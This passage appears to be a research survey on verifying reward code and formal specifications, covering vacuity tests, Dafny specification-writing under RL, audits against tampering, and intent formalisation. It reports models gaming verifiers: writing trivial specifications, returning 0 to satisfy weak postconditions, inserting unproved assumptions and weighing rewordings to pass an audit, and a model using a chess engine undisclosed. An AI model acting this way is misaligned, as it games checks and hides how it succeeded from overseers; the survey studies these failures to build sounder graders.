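*The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, because a grader captures only part of what people want and stronger models find more of the gaps. Rajan's results support this for test suites. On the same 49 tasks with the same tests, the newer of two attacking models found hacks in more than twice as many tasks as the other.

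The Qwen Team added a monitor that detects suspicious behaviour, such as searching for the original fix online, and penalises it during training. A reviewing model regularly examines new attempts, and the team adds any new tricks it finds to the monitor's list. On three benchmarks, the share of tasks that a model passed using such tricks fell from 29% to 0.6%, and the share it passed without them rose from 40% to 61%. But these figures rely on the same monitor, so passes that used tricks it missed were counted as passes without tricks.

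Zhang's small models did not get better at exploiting their tests, which suggests that the decline in grader reliability is not inevitable. The models wrote short functions and could not search for solutions or inspect the tests. The Qwen Team also cites Rice's theorem to support its argument, but the theorem applies equally to weak and strong models, so it doesn't explain why a grader would become less reliable over time.

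An audit that relies on attacks has to be repeated with each stronger model, unlike a proof that an answer parser accepts only the intended format.

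## Properties that are too weak or hold for the wrong reason

A model checker can correctly report that a flawed property holds. For example, "every request is eventually granted", or G(request → F grant), is true on every run if no request ever occurs, even in a system that could never grant anything. This is called vacuous satisfaction, which means that the formula holds but part of it has no effect on the result. One of the printed properties of the UPPAAL racing reward may have this fault, because its condition may never be true.

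The classical test replaces one part of the formula with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and runs the check again. Replacing "grant" with "false" turns the example into G ¬request, which means "no request ever occurs". If the model satisfies this formula too, the first result did not depend on "grant".

The test can reveal gaps in an environment model. Suppose the model of the key-and-door world again lacks the action "drop", and the designer checks that after dropping the key, the agent never gets another key bonus. The formula is G(p → G ¬b), where p means "the agent drops the key" and b means "the machine gives the key bonus". This formula holds, but so does the stricter formula G ¬p, from which the designer learns that no agent in the model can drop the key.

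The test's result depends on how the property is worded, though. The property "the key bonus comes at most once", written G(b → X G ¬b), also passes in this faulty model. Replacing the second b with "true" gives a formula that forbids the bonus altogether. That formula fails as soon as the agent picks up the key, so the test finds nothing wrong.

### Policies that avoid the condition

Even if requests can occur in the model, a trained policy may never encounter one. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, adapts the classical test to policies. The main example is FrozenLake, a small grid world where the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. One square has the label "act" and another the label "reset", and the formula is

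F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset).

The last clause requires an agent that enters the "act" square to visit "reset" afterwards. Two paths reach the goal in eight moves, avoid every hole and earn the same reward. One goes through "act" and later "reset", while the other avoids "act". Replacing "reset" with "false" turns the last clause into G ¬act. The path that avoids "act" still satisfies the formula, so it did not need to visit "reset" to satisfy the original. The path through "act" now violates the formula, so its visit to "reset" was necessary.

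For a policy π and a part ψ of the formula, Bacchiani defines the vacuity score as

V(π) = 1 − Pr(ψ was needed | the run satisfies the formula),

where "needed" means that the run fails the stricter version. Suppose a policy satisfies the formula in 80 of 100 runs, and 20 of those 80 go through "act" and "reset". Its score for "reset" is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. If no run satisfies the formula, the score is undefined.

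A high score may be due to the environment rather than the policy, so Bacchiani also calculates an environmental floor, the lowest score of any policy that satisfies the formula with at least a chosen probability. If random events kept at least half of all successful runs away from "act", the floor would be 0.5, and only 0.25 of the policy's 0.75 would come from its own choices. In FrozenLake the floor is 0, because the agent can always take the path through "act".

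Bacchiani trained 50 FrozenLake agents on each of three rewards: the environment's own, a reward given at the end if the run satisfied the formula, and the same final reward with potential-based shaping. Each agent's score was compared with the average for agents that had nearly the same success rate and return. Agents trained on the final reward alone scored 0.24 above that average (95% interval 0.15 to 0.33), and those with shaping scored 0.17 below it (0.06 to 0.27 below). Agents trained on the environment's own reward showed no clear difference. Both formula-based rewards have the same best policies, so comparing best returns could not have predicted the gap between them, which comes from how the learner settles on one of several equally good policies.

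In Taxi, another grid world, the agent had to visit a certain location after triggering a maintenance warning. Every agent avoided the warning, so the clause was vacuous for all of them. Bacchiani attributes this to the environment, but the fact that every trained agent avoided the warning doesn't prove that every successful policy must. Calculating the floor would settle whether a successful policy could trigger it. In a simulated water tank, the clauses about switching the valve had a score of 0 for agents trained on the formula, so every successful run exercised them.

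A high score isn't necessarily a fault. If the clause is "after breaking a vase, the agent sweeps up the pieces", the best policy breaks no vases, so its runs don't show whether the agent would sweep up if someone else broke one. Bacchiani recommends adding tests that force the condition to occur.

### Why retraining is a poor test of a clause

One way to test whether a clause influenced training is to weaken it, retrain and compare the policies. Bacchiani proves that this comparison can be uninformative. Suppose every run that satisfies the original formula also satisfies the weaker one, and the reward is 1 if the run satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. If a policy satisfies the original formula with probability 1, it earns the maximum reward under both formulas and is therefore optimal for both. It is also optimal for both with the potential-based shaping used in the experiments.

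In FrozenLake, removing the reset clause leaves F goal ∧ G ¬hole. Both eight-move paths were best policies before the change and still are. The change only adds new best policies, such as one that enters "act" and never visits "reset". If the retrained agent behaves as before, the clause may still have been the only thing ruling out those policies. If the agent behaves differently, the learner may just have broken a tie differently. A checker with a full model of the environment avoids this problem by searching all the best policies under the weaker reward for one that violates the removed clause.

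To show that a valid comparison can detect an influence, Bacchiani trained 50 agents to visit "act" on the way to the goal and 50 to avoid it. No path can do both, so the two objectives share no best policy. Every agent achieved its objective, and the squares the two groups visited differed far more than chance would explain.

Bacchiani also examined 173 published specifications (149 formulas and 24 reward-machine tasks), which contain 4,526 parts that an experimenter might weaken. The automatic screen flagged 3,482 of these because weakening them gives the same result as weakening another part. In the reset clause, for example, replacing "reset" with "true" and replacing "act" with "false" both make the clause true on every run, so retraining could not show which part mattered. The screen also flagged 1,297 parts as necessary for the whole formula, like "goal" in F goal, and some parts had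 both flags. Only 631 parts (14%) passed. These figures measure how often weakening a clause makes a poor experiment, not how often published specifications hold vacuously.

### When the model writes the property

Weak properties are a bigger problem when a model earns reward for satisfying them, because training then favours whatever satisfies them most easily. Several studies show this with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny specification has preconditions (`requires`), which define the inputs a program accepts, and postconditions (`ensures`), which define what must be true of the result. The verifier tries to prove that the code meets the specification for every accepted input.

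In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models to write specifications for existing code. When the reward depended only on whether the output compiled and verified, the models left out clauses that were hard to prove and added trivial ones, such as `"abc" == "abc"` and `500 <= 5000`. For a program that finds the letter p in an n-by-n grid, one model's specification required only that each coordinate of the answer be at least −1 and less than n. A program that always returned (0, 0) would meet that specification.

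Yan's team then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. The new specification must accept every input that the reference accepts, and for those inputs its guarantee must imply the reference's guarantee. Dafny can prove both. The first condition is needed because a specification with `requires false` accepts no inputs, so any guarantee verifies. The code must also verify against the new specification, which rules out `ensures false`. That guarantee implies every other guarantee, but no program that returns a result can meet it.

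The table shows results on 512 programs not used in training. In each cell, the first figure is the share of specifications that verified, and the second is the share at least as strong as the reference.

| Model size | Trained on examples only | Rewarded for verifying | Also rewarded for strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 33.6% / 18.0% | 92.8% / 20.7% | 65.8% / 30.1% |
| 3 billion | 48.0% / 26.6% | 85.2% / 30.7% | 75.0% / 44.7% |
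| 14 billion | 62.9% / 34.2% | 92.6% / 37.3% | 85.9% / 55.3% |

For the middle model, the verifier's reward raised the first figure by 37 percentage points but the second by only 4. Adding the strength reward lowered the first by 10 points and raised the second by 14. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the references, so if a reference leaves something out, the strength reward doesn't penalise a model for leaving it out too.

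### When the given property has gaps

A model can also exploit a weak specification that it isn't allowed to change. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny code for given specifications. The model received a reward of 1 for code that verified, 0.1 for code that only compiled, and 0 if it altered the specification. Its average reward on 265 held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

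Tan then read the logged outputs for five of those tasks. One task, Cowbell Packing, required only that the result be at least 0, and the model's program returned 0 for every input. Another asked for the remaining area of a farm. Its specification defined a helper function that computes ab − a − b + 1 and required the result to equal the helper's value, and the model's program just called the helper.

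Returning 0 gives wrong answers, so it is a loophole for anyone who wants the packing problem solved. Calling the helper always gives the right answer, so it is a loophole only if the model is meant to do the calculation itself. That requirement matters to someone training a model to program, but not to someone who needs the area of a farm.

Five tasks are too few to show how common these faults were. Tan then had a language model rate 2,334 tasks from a wider collection on difficulty, how well the specification matched the description, and how much of the answer the specification gave away. The 1,149 tasks that passed formed a new dataset, on which the held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The drop from 0.581 doesn't measure how much of the earlier reward came from loopholes, because the new tasks came from more sources and the filter also removed easy ones. In a later run,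 a 30-billion-parameter model solved 31.1% of the held-out tasks, with up to four attempts at each and feedback from the verifier.

### Outputs that a specification should reject

A vacuity test would not detect the fault in Cowbell Packing. The property "the result is at least 0" isn't vacuous, because a program that returns −1 violates it. Checking the specification against known wrong answers is a better test. If the correct answer for some input is 5, a good specification should reject 0, but this one accepts it.

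*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates such tests automatically. It runs an existing program on various inputs, records the outputs, and has a language model suggest plausible wrong ones. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, the input [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] gives 5, and the wrong outputs are 3, 14 and 100. For the empty list, the program returns −1 and the wrong output is 99. A specification that covers only non-empty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every element rejects 3 but accepts the other three wrong outputs. Also requiring the result to be in the list rules out 14 and 100, but the specification still accepts 99 because it doesn't cover the empty list.

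Huang's team built 58,256 of these tests for 5,002 programs at a cost of about $250, then trained models to write specifications. A specification scores up to 0.5 for valid code that compiles and verifies, and up to another 0.5 for the share of wrong outputs it rejects. Vacuous specifications such as `ensures true` score zero. Without this rule, they would score 0.5 for verifying, more than the 0.2 given to a serious attempt that compiled but didn't verify.

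One program checks whether a list contains an item with a given name. The reference specification requires the item to be in the list if the program returns "true". It places no condition on "false", so it rejects only two of eight wrong outputs. A model trained to match or exceed the reference, as in Re:Form, wrote a specification that also covered the case where the item comes first, and it rejected five. This specification was already stronger than the reference, so improving it further would not have increased the model's reward. A model trained with Huang's tests wrote a specification that requires the program to return "true" exactly when the item is in the list, which rejects all eight.

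On 232 longer programs, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way rejected 24.3% of wrong outputs on average, compared with 18.2% before reinforcement learning and 17.6% for the model trained against references. Only 10.4% of its specifications verified, up from about 5%.

Rewarding specifications for rejecting wrong outputs without requiring a proof makes them too strong. When Huang's team trained a smaller model without the reward for verifying, its rejection rate rose from 22.2% to 29.4%, but fewer of its specifications verified than before reinforcement learning. A specification must also accept correct outputs, because one that forbids every output would reject all the wrong ones.

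In this method, an output is wrong if the program doesn't produce it. If the program has a bug, the tests treat the buggy output as correct and may treat the intended one as wrong. Each program also has only about a dozen tests, so a specification can reject every wrong output in them and still be too weak.

### Protecting the property from the model

When the specification is part of the file that the model submits, the model may change it to something easier to prove. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* guards against this by auditing every submission. A program compares the submitted specification with the original, clause by clause. Reformatting is allowed, but adding, removing or altering a clause is not. The audit also looks for commands that make the verifier accept something without proof.

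The scores make cheating worse than an honest failure:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| partial proof of the original specification | 0 to 1 |
| proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| no submission | −1.5 |
| proof that relies on an unproved assumption | −2 or less |

In one logged attempt, the model submitted a nearly empty program, which the verifier accepted. The audit detected that the specification was missing, and the model then restored the original program and proved it correct on the next attempt. In another task, no program could meet the specification, so the model inserted an unproved assumption. The verifier accepted the result, but the audit rejected it. The model then considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass the audit. That part of the audit relies on a list of forbidden commands, so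 it would miss any that aren't listed.

Early in training on DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on the model's size. For the largest model, with 35 billion parameters, the failure rate fell to nearly zero, and the share of held-out coding tasks it solved with a proof and an intact specification rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. But the audit protects weak specifications too, so a program that returned 0 for Cowbell Packing would pass it and earn full marks.

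The audit also can't show whether the verified program is the one that matters. In another experiment, the model had to repair real software and write a separate, verified program with the behaviour the repair required. At the last evaluation, 87.2% of the separate programs passed verification with their specifications intact, but only 72.5% of the repairs passed the software's own tests.

### Testing the properties of reward code

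Designers can use similar tests on the properties they check reward programs against. For example, they can deliberately introduce faults into the program and see whether the check fails. Huang and colleagues mention MutDafny, a tool that does this for Dafny specifications. The table applies the idea to the key-and-door function. The property is "the key bonus comes at most once", and the environment model lets the agent drop the key and pick it up again.

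| Change to the function | Does the check fail? | What the designer learns |
|---|---|---|
| never store `key_paid` | yes | the property covers repeated key bonuses |
| pay 0.2 instead of 0.02 for a step forward | no | the property sets no limit on step rewards |
| subtract 0.3 for opening the door instead of adding it | no | the property doesn't require opening the door to pay |
| pay for the door only after paying for the key | no | nothing, because the door stays locked without the key |

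As the last row shows, a change that makes no difference in the environment passes the check even if the property is good, so someone has to decide which undetected changes matter.

A designer can test a property against recordings of known bad runs. An agent that circles for most of an episode before finishing would still satisfy "the agent eventually reaches the goal", which shows that the property needs a deadline. The property should also accept at least one good run, or the designer may set a deadline that no policy can meet. The recordings only cover behaviour that someone has seen or imagined, so a property that passes may still allow a kind of circling that nobody thought of.

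Properties copied from the code pass many of these tests without showing whether the code does what the designer wants. Suppose a language model reads the key-and-door function and proposes the property "a step forward pays 0.02, the first time with the key pays 0.2, and the first time the door is open pays 0.3". Changing any of these amounts makes the check fail, so the property looks strong. But the original function passes the check even though its rewards can make circling the best policy.

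## Whether checking only moves the problem into the specification

A property that can expose such faults has to come from the designer's intent, which usually exists only as a sentence of instructions and some unstated assumptions. Sceptics of formal verification argue that turning it into a formula replaces one hard problem with another. Applied to reward code, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

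1. A formal check needs a formal property.
2. A passed check is worth only as much as the property's match with the designer's intent.
3. Writing a property that captures the intent is as hard as writing a correct reward.
4. So checking gains nothing.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, put the complaint bluntly: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". The target was a proposal to prove AI systems safe with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. (Hatfield-Dodds maintains a popular software-testing library and supports formal verification as one method among several.)

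*Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from Galois, a company that verifies software for clients, goes further and argues that for most systems nobody could write a precise and coherent specification, even with unlimited effort. It predicts that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, engineers will soon verify every compiler and then get stuck, because "Even Claude can't tell us what to want".

The first two premises are sound. Unlike a search for dead code, a search for loopholes needs a statement of intent. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu et al., 2025) expresses the second premise mathematically. It treats the user's intent as a set of acceptable programs that only the user knows. A formal specification defines a second set, and a verifier can test whether a program belongs to that second set. Only the user can judge how well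 the two sets match. The argument therefore depends on the third premise.

### Properties that cover less than the task

A designer can check a property that covers only part of the task. Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal, with γ = 0.99. The safe route takes 20 steps. A shortcut takes 10, but one time in twenty the agent slips into lava on step 5 and the episode ends. The best policy takes the shortcut unless the reward program subtracts at least 0.87 for entering lava. If the agent slips only one time in a hundred, the penalty has to be at least 8.1. The property G ¬lava, "the agent never enters lava", is the same in both cases, and writing it doesn't require the designer to choose a penalty.

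Galois gives a similar example from ordinary software. The Rust compiler checks that a program written in the safe part of the language will cause no memory errors. The program may still misbehave in many other ways, but the guarantee is useful, and nobody had to specify the whole program to get it.

An agent that never moves satisfies the partial property G ¬lava, so the designer needs further properties to cover the rest of the task, and each addition makes the specification harder to get right. And if every route carries some risk, no policy avoids lava with certainty, so the designer has to choose an acceptable probability, which is the kind of number that the property had made unnecessary. The third premise is right about complete intent, since a guarantee against every possible loophole would require the true reward, but it is wrong about many of the single requirements that a designer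 may care about most.

A property is also easier to write because it doesn't have to teach the agent anything. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) gives an example in which an agent in a world of nine rooms must reach a middle region and then a goal, but part of the region is a trap with no way out. The specification is correct, because a trapped agent never reaches the goal. But it is a poor basis for a reward, because an agent can complete the first stage by walking into the trap.

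AutoSpec samples the agent's attempts, narrows the region by removing the places where those attempts fail, and trains again. It can also add waypoints or alternative routes. Every run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original, so a checker can keep using the original. However, the refined version inherits any mistake in the original, so if the designer named the wrong goal, AutoSpec helps the agent reach it.

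### Two descriptions of the same intent

A property can be worth having even if it is as hard to write as the reward, because a mistake in one may show up as a conflict with the other. Suppose one person writes the reward and another writes the property, and each independently misreads one instruction in ten. Both will misread the same instruction about 1% of the time. When only one of them misreads it, the reward and the property will differ, and a check may reveal the mistake.

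Lahiri (2026) reports evidence for this from ordinary software in *Intent Formalization*. Language models read descriptions of Java functions and wrote conditions that the outputs should meet. These conditions caught one in eight of the hundreds of real bugs tested. Daikon, an older tool that infers conditions from a program's runs, had missed some of the bugs they caught. Daikon's conditions describe what the program does, including its mistakes, whereas the language models also had a description of what it was meant to do.

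Independence is hard to achieve when language models write both descriptions. Councilman and colleagues asked six models for programs that copy a file from one path to another, in a language for managing remote computers. They meant a copy within the remote computer, but all six models wrote programs that copied the file from the controlling computer. If one of these models had also written the property, it would probably have misread the instruction the same way, and the check would have passed. In the calculation above, a shared misreading raises the rate of undetected mistakes from at most 1% to as much as 10%. Using a different model for the property might not have helped, because all six made the same choice.

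A designer's response to a failed check can also destroy the property's independence from the reward. If a language model rewrites the property until the reward passes, the property ends up describing the reward. After a failure, the designer has to go back to the intent to decide whether the property or the reward is wrong.

### Counterexamples as questions

Designers often discover a requirement only when they see behavior that violates it. The earlier property, "the agent reaches the goal within 100 steps", allowed a policy that pushed against walls for most of those steps. A designer who sees this run knows at once that the property is missing something they hadn't thought of.

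TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, uses examples in this way for ordinary code. A language model writes several candidate programs, and TiCoder looks for inputs that give different outputs. For the request "Find the shared elements from two lists", the user might have to decide whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user answers no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeated elements. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about generated code rose from 40% to 84%. The same idea would work for rewards. A program could find two candidate rewards with different best policies, and the designer could choose the better behaviour.

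A check produces a counterexample only when it fails, so a property that is too weak produces none. The designer then needs to see runs that satisfy the property. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that generates such runs from a formula so that users can compare them with what they meant and revise the formula. Its developers used it while writing formulas for dangerous traffic situations and found it helpful even for people trained in logic.

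Examples can reveal what people intend only if they already have an intention. When Galois asks clients whether a specification should allow some behaviour, they often say they don't know because they haven't thought about that situation. Other clients learn that their system violates its specification and say the violation doesn't matter.

### From sentences to formulas

Language models can do much of the work of writing formulas. Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2023) built *nl2spec*, a tool that translates a sentence into temporal logic and shows which phrase produced which part of the formula. For "whenever a holds, b holds as well", it wrongly produced G(a ∧ b), which requires both to always be true. After the user corrected the part for "b holds as well", the language model produced the right formula, G(a → b).

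Five experts supplied 36 sentences that they expected to be difficult. Codex, an OpenAI model from 2022, translated 16 correctly at the first attempt. After users edited the parts, in an average of 1.4 rounds per sentence, the number of correct translations rose to 31. One of the five remaining failures was "Once a happened, b won't happen again". The property that an agent gets the key bonus at most once has the same form.

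Newer models would presumably translate more of the sentences, but a better translator doesn't make a sentence less ambiguous. At least nine of the 36 had more than one reading. One was "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps". The expert meant that b holds either at the same step as a or at the next one, but the tool's formula requires b exactly two steps later. The table adds a third reading, that b holds at both of the next two steps, and shows which runs satisfy each reading if a holds only at step 0.

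| b holds at | Expert: b ∨ X b | Tool: X X b | Both steps: X b ∧ X X b |
|---|---|---|---|
| step 1 only | yes | no | no |
| step 2 only | no | yes | no |
| steps 1 and 2 | yes | yes | yes |

A program can find such runs by converting each reading into an automaton and searching for a sequence that one accepts and another rejects. A user can then choose between two runs without knowing any logic. The comparison can also show that two readings are equivalent, so there is no need to ask the user. Cosler and colleagues give "a holds until b holds or always a holds" as an example of ambiguous grouping, but the two groupings, (a U b) ∨ G a and a U (b ∨ G a), are true on exactly the same runs.

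### Checking a new formula against old rules

A designer who already trusts some safety rules can test a new formula against them. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (Li, Tian and Zhong, 2025) describes a system called AutoSafeLTL that does this. GPT-4 translates driving instructions into a formula, and a program converts the formula and a base rule into Büchi automata. A language-inclusion check then tests whether every run the formula allows also satisfies the rule. If the check finds a run that doesn't, a language model interprets the violation and suggests a correction, GPT-4 rewrites the formula, and the check runs again.

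Only one of the first translations of 50 instructions complied with the base rule. After the corrections, AutoSafeLTL produced formulas for 36 of the 50, and all 36 passed the check. The other 14 failed because the software crashed, 25 rounds weren't enough, or no formula for the task could comply. Li and colleagues report that 88% of the output was consistent in meaning with the instructions.

Their worked example shows how a formula can pass after losing part of the task. The instruction begins with "go straight for 200 meters". In the final formula, this becomes F straight_200m ∨ G ¬straight_200m, which means that the car does this at some time or never does. Every run satisfies that condition, so the formula no longer requires the car to go straight.

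The base rule has a problem too. As printed, it requires a car that never goes straight and never turns right to be driving straight for a kilometre and arriving at its destination at every step. A parked car breaks this rule, as does almost any ordinary trip, which may be why nearly all the first translations failed. The final formula allows a parked car if a label about the destination is true at the second step. The printed formula therefore doesn't comply with the printed rule, so either the paper contains misprints or the check went wrong. Li's team assumes that the safety rules are given and correct. In this example, the sceptic's second premise applies to the rule as much as to the formula.

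### Can users confirm a formula?

Since only the user knows what they intend, Councilman and colleagues want the user to approve a formal query before any verification starts. Their query language resembles English but has an exact meaning. A request to move a file becomes `move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"`, which states which computer holds the file. The query leaves out technical details that a user couldn't judge, such as the name of a software package on a particular operating system, and a knowledge base supplies them.

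The verifier, Astrogator, compares each generated program with the query. It also lists actions and assumptions that the query doesn't mention, so that the user can reject them. In a test on 1,260 programs for 21 tasks, Astrogator accepted 277 of the 334 correct programs and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones. Of the 70 incorrect programs it accepted, 49 came from the task of copying a file. Those programs would give the right result if the two computers held identical files. Astrogator listed this assumption, but the test counted programs as accepted without asking anyone about their assumptions. The researchers wrote all the queries by hand and ran no user study, so the results don't show whether users would notice a wrong query.

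*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) gives reason to doubt that people would notice loopholes in a formal specification. In the study, 62 people, only some of whom knew formal methods, read formulas in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for changing quantities such as position. They judged whether every plan that satisfied each formula would win a game of capture the flag. On average, they were right 45% of the time. Half of the formulas were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants usually approved valid formulas but also tended to approve those that allowed a loss. They were nearly as confident when wrong as when right, and restating the formulas in English or as decision trees made no significant difference.

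This tendency to approve is especially harmful for user confirmation, because the verifier then proves a property nobody wanted. But Siu's participants had a harder task than confirming a query, since they had to work out the consequences of a formula in a game, which a model checker does well. People seem to do better when they only have to say what a formula means. According to Siu and colleagues, *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) found many mistakes when people translated English into LTL but few in the other direction. Those participants were students and researchers with some training in formal methods. It may therefore work best if a language model writes the formula, a checker works out its consequences, and the user judges examples.

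### A chess test with an engine in reach

A recent experiment shows how hard it can be to decide whether a behaviour exploits a loophole. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra plays chess against a strong program. The prompt told the model that the test would measure "your ability to play chess", and that only a win would score. A chess engine was available on the same computer. Astra used it in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned it in its final answers.

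Hoang then added a file that defined "your own ability" as what the model can work out through its own knowledge and reasoning. The file didn't mention engines or tools. Astra read the definition, didn't use the engine in any of five games, and lost all five. Hoang next tried 41 wordings and tested the most promising ones in ten new games each. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" reduced engine use to one game in ten. Linking a file that contained only "Your own knowledge." left it at three in ten.

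The five games show that the wording made a large difference, but they are too few to show that the definition works reliably, since the true rate of engine use could still be as high as 45%.

Hoang argues that the original prompt was ambiguous, because a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. On this view, the first result doesn't show that Astra knowingly broke a rule. The change in behaviour doesn't settle whether it did, because a clear definition can resolve a real misunderstanding but can also make a rule harder to ignore for a model that already understood it. Astra's silence about the engine is consistent with either explanation. Hoang does accept that a test of chess ability reasonably implies that the model should choose its own moves.

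The instructions were ambiguous, but the definition of a loophole used for reward code doesn't depend on what Astra understood. The grader gives 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. If the intended property is "the model chooses its moves by its own reasoning", the grader has a loophole, because using the engine violates that property and earns more than playing honestly. If the intended property allows any tool on the computer, using the engine doesn't violate it.

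Hoang's definition changed only the instructions, so the grader would still have given full marks for a win with the engine. If a developer trained a model on this grader, the reward would favour engine use even with the definition in the prompt.

In a comment on the post, Brendan Long objects that a user can't try every wording and keep the one that works. To use a model safely, people need to know beforehand that it will do what they meant. A formal check before training could help. If the environment model includes the engine, a search for winning runs finds one that uses it, and the designer has to decide whether to allow it. The check can't find such a run if the modeller forgot to include the engine.

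### Four kinds of missing intent

The chess test also shows that intent can be missing from a specification in several ways, each of which needs a different remedy.

| The intent is | In the chess test | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| unwritten | the prompt has no rule about engines | asking the evaluator |
| vague | a search program that the model writes itself may or may not count as its own ability | a decision on borderline cases |
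| disputed | one evaluator wants to test the model alone, another the model with its tools | agreement between people |
| not expressible | the log of commands doesn't show whether a move came from the model's own reasoning | a new way of observing it |

Formal checking works best when the designer knows what they want but didn't think to write it down, because a counterexample prompts them to state it. The agent that circles instead of reaching its goal is an example, since any designer who saw that run would reject it.

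When the intent is vague, the designer may look at a counterexample and still not know whether it is a loophole. According to the chess prompt, Python and a chess library are available, so a model could write its own program to search for good moves. Hoang's definition requires the model's decisions to come from its own thinking, which could rule out such a program or allow it as a product of that thinking. An evaluator can write a property for behaviour that is clearly wrong, such as running a ready-made engine, and leave borderline cases for people to review. A proof then covers less behaviour, but it doesn't depend on an arbitrary boundary.

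Vagueness and dispute often occur together. Galois spent several years trying to formalise the PDF format, which has an official standard. Most of the files in a large collection were neither clearly valid nor clearly bad. PDF readers try to repair faulty files in slightly different ways, so two programs may interpret the same file differently. The resulting specification matched neither what existing readers do nor an agreed view of what they should do. For a disputed reward, a checker can show which side's property the program violates, but it can't determine which property the program should satisfy.

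People may agree on a clear intent but have no formal proposition that expresses it. Hatfield-Dodds discusses a proposal to require machines that make DNA to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Biologists don't know enough to define "safe" in terms of the sequence. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology all lack complete sets of symbolic rules from which such proofs could start.

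A designer may use the nearest available proposition instead. AutoSafeLTL automatically replaces each proposition in a task with the most similar one from its safety rules. In the chess test, the nearest substitute for "the model relies on its own reasoning" is "the model never runs an engine", which a program can check from the log. A model that wrote its own search program would satisfy this substitute without relying on its own reasoning.
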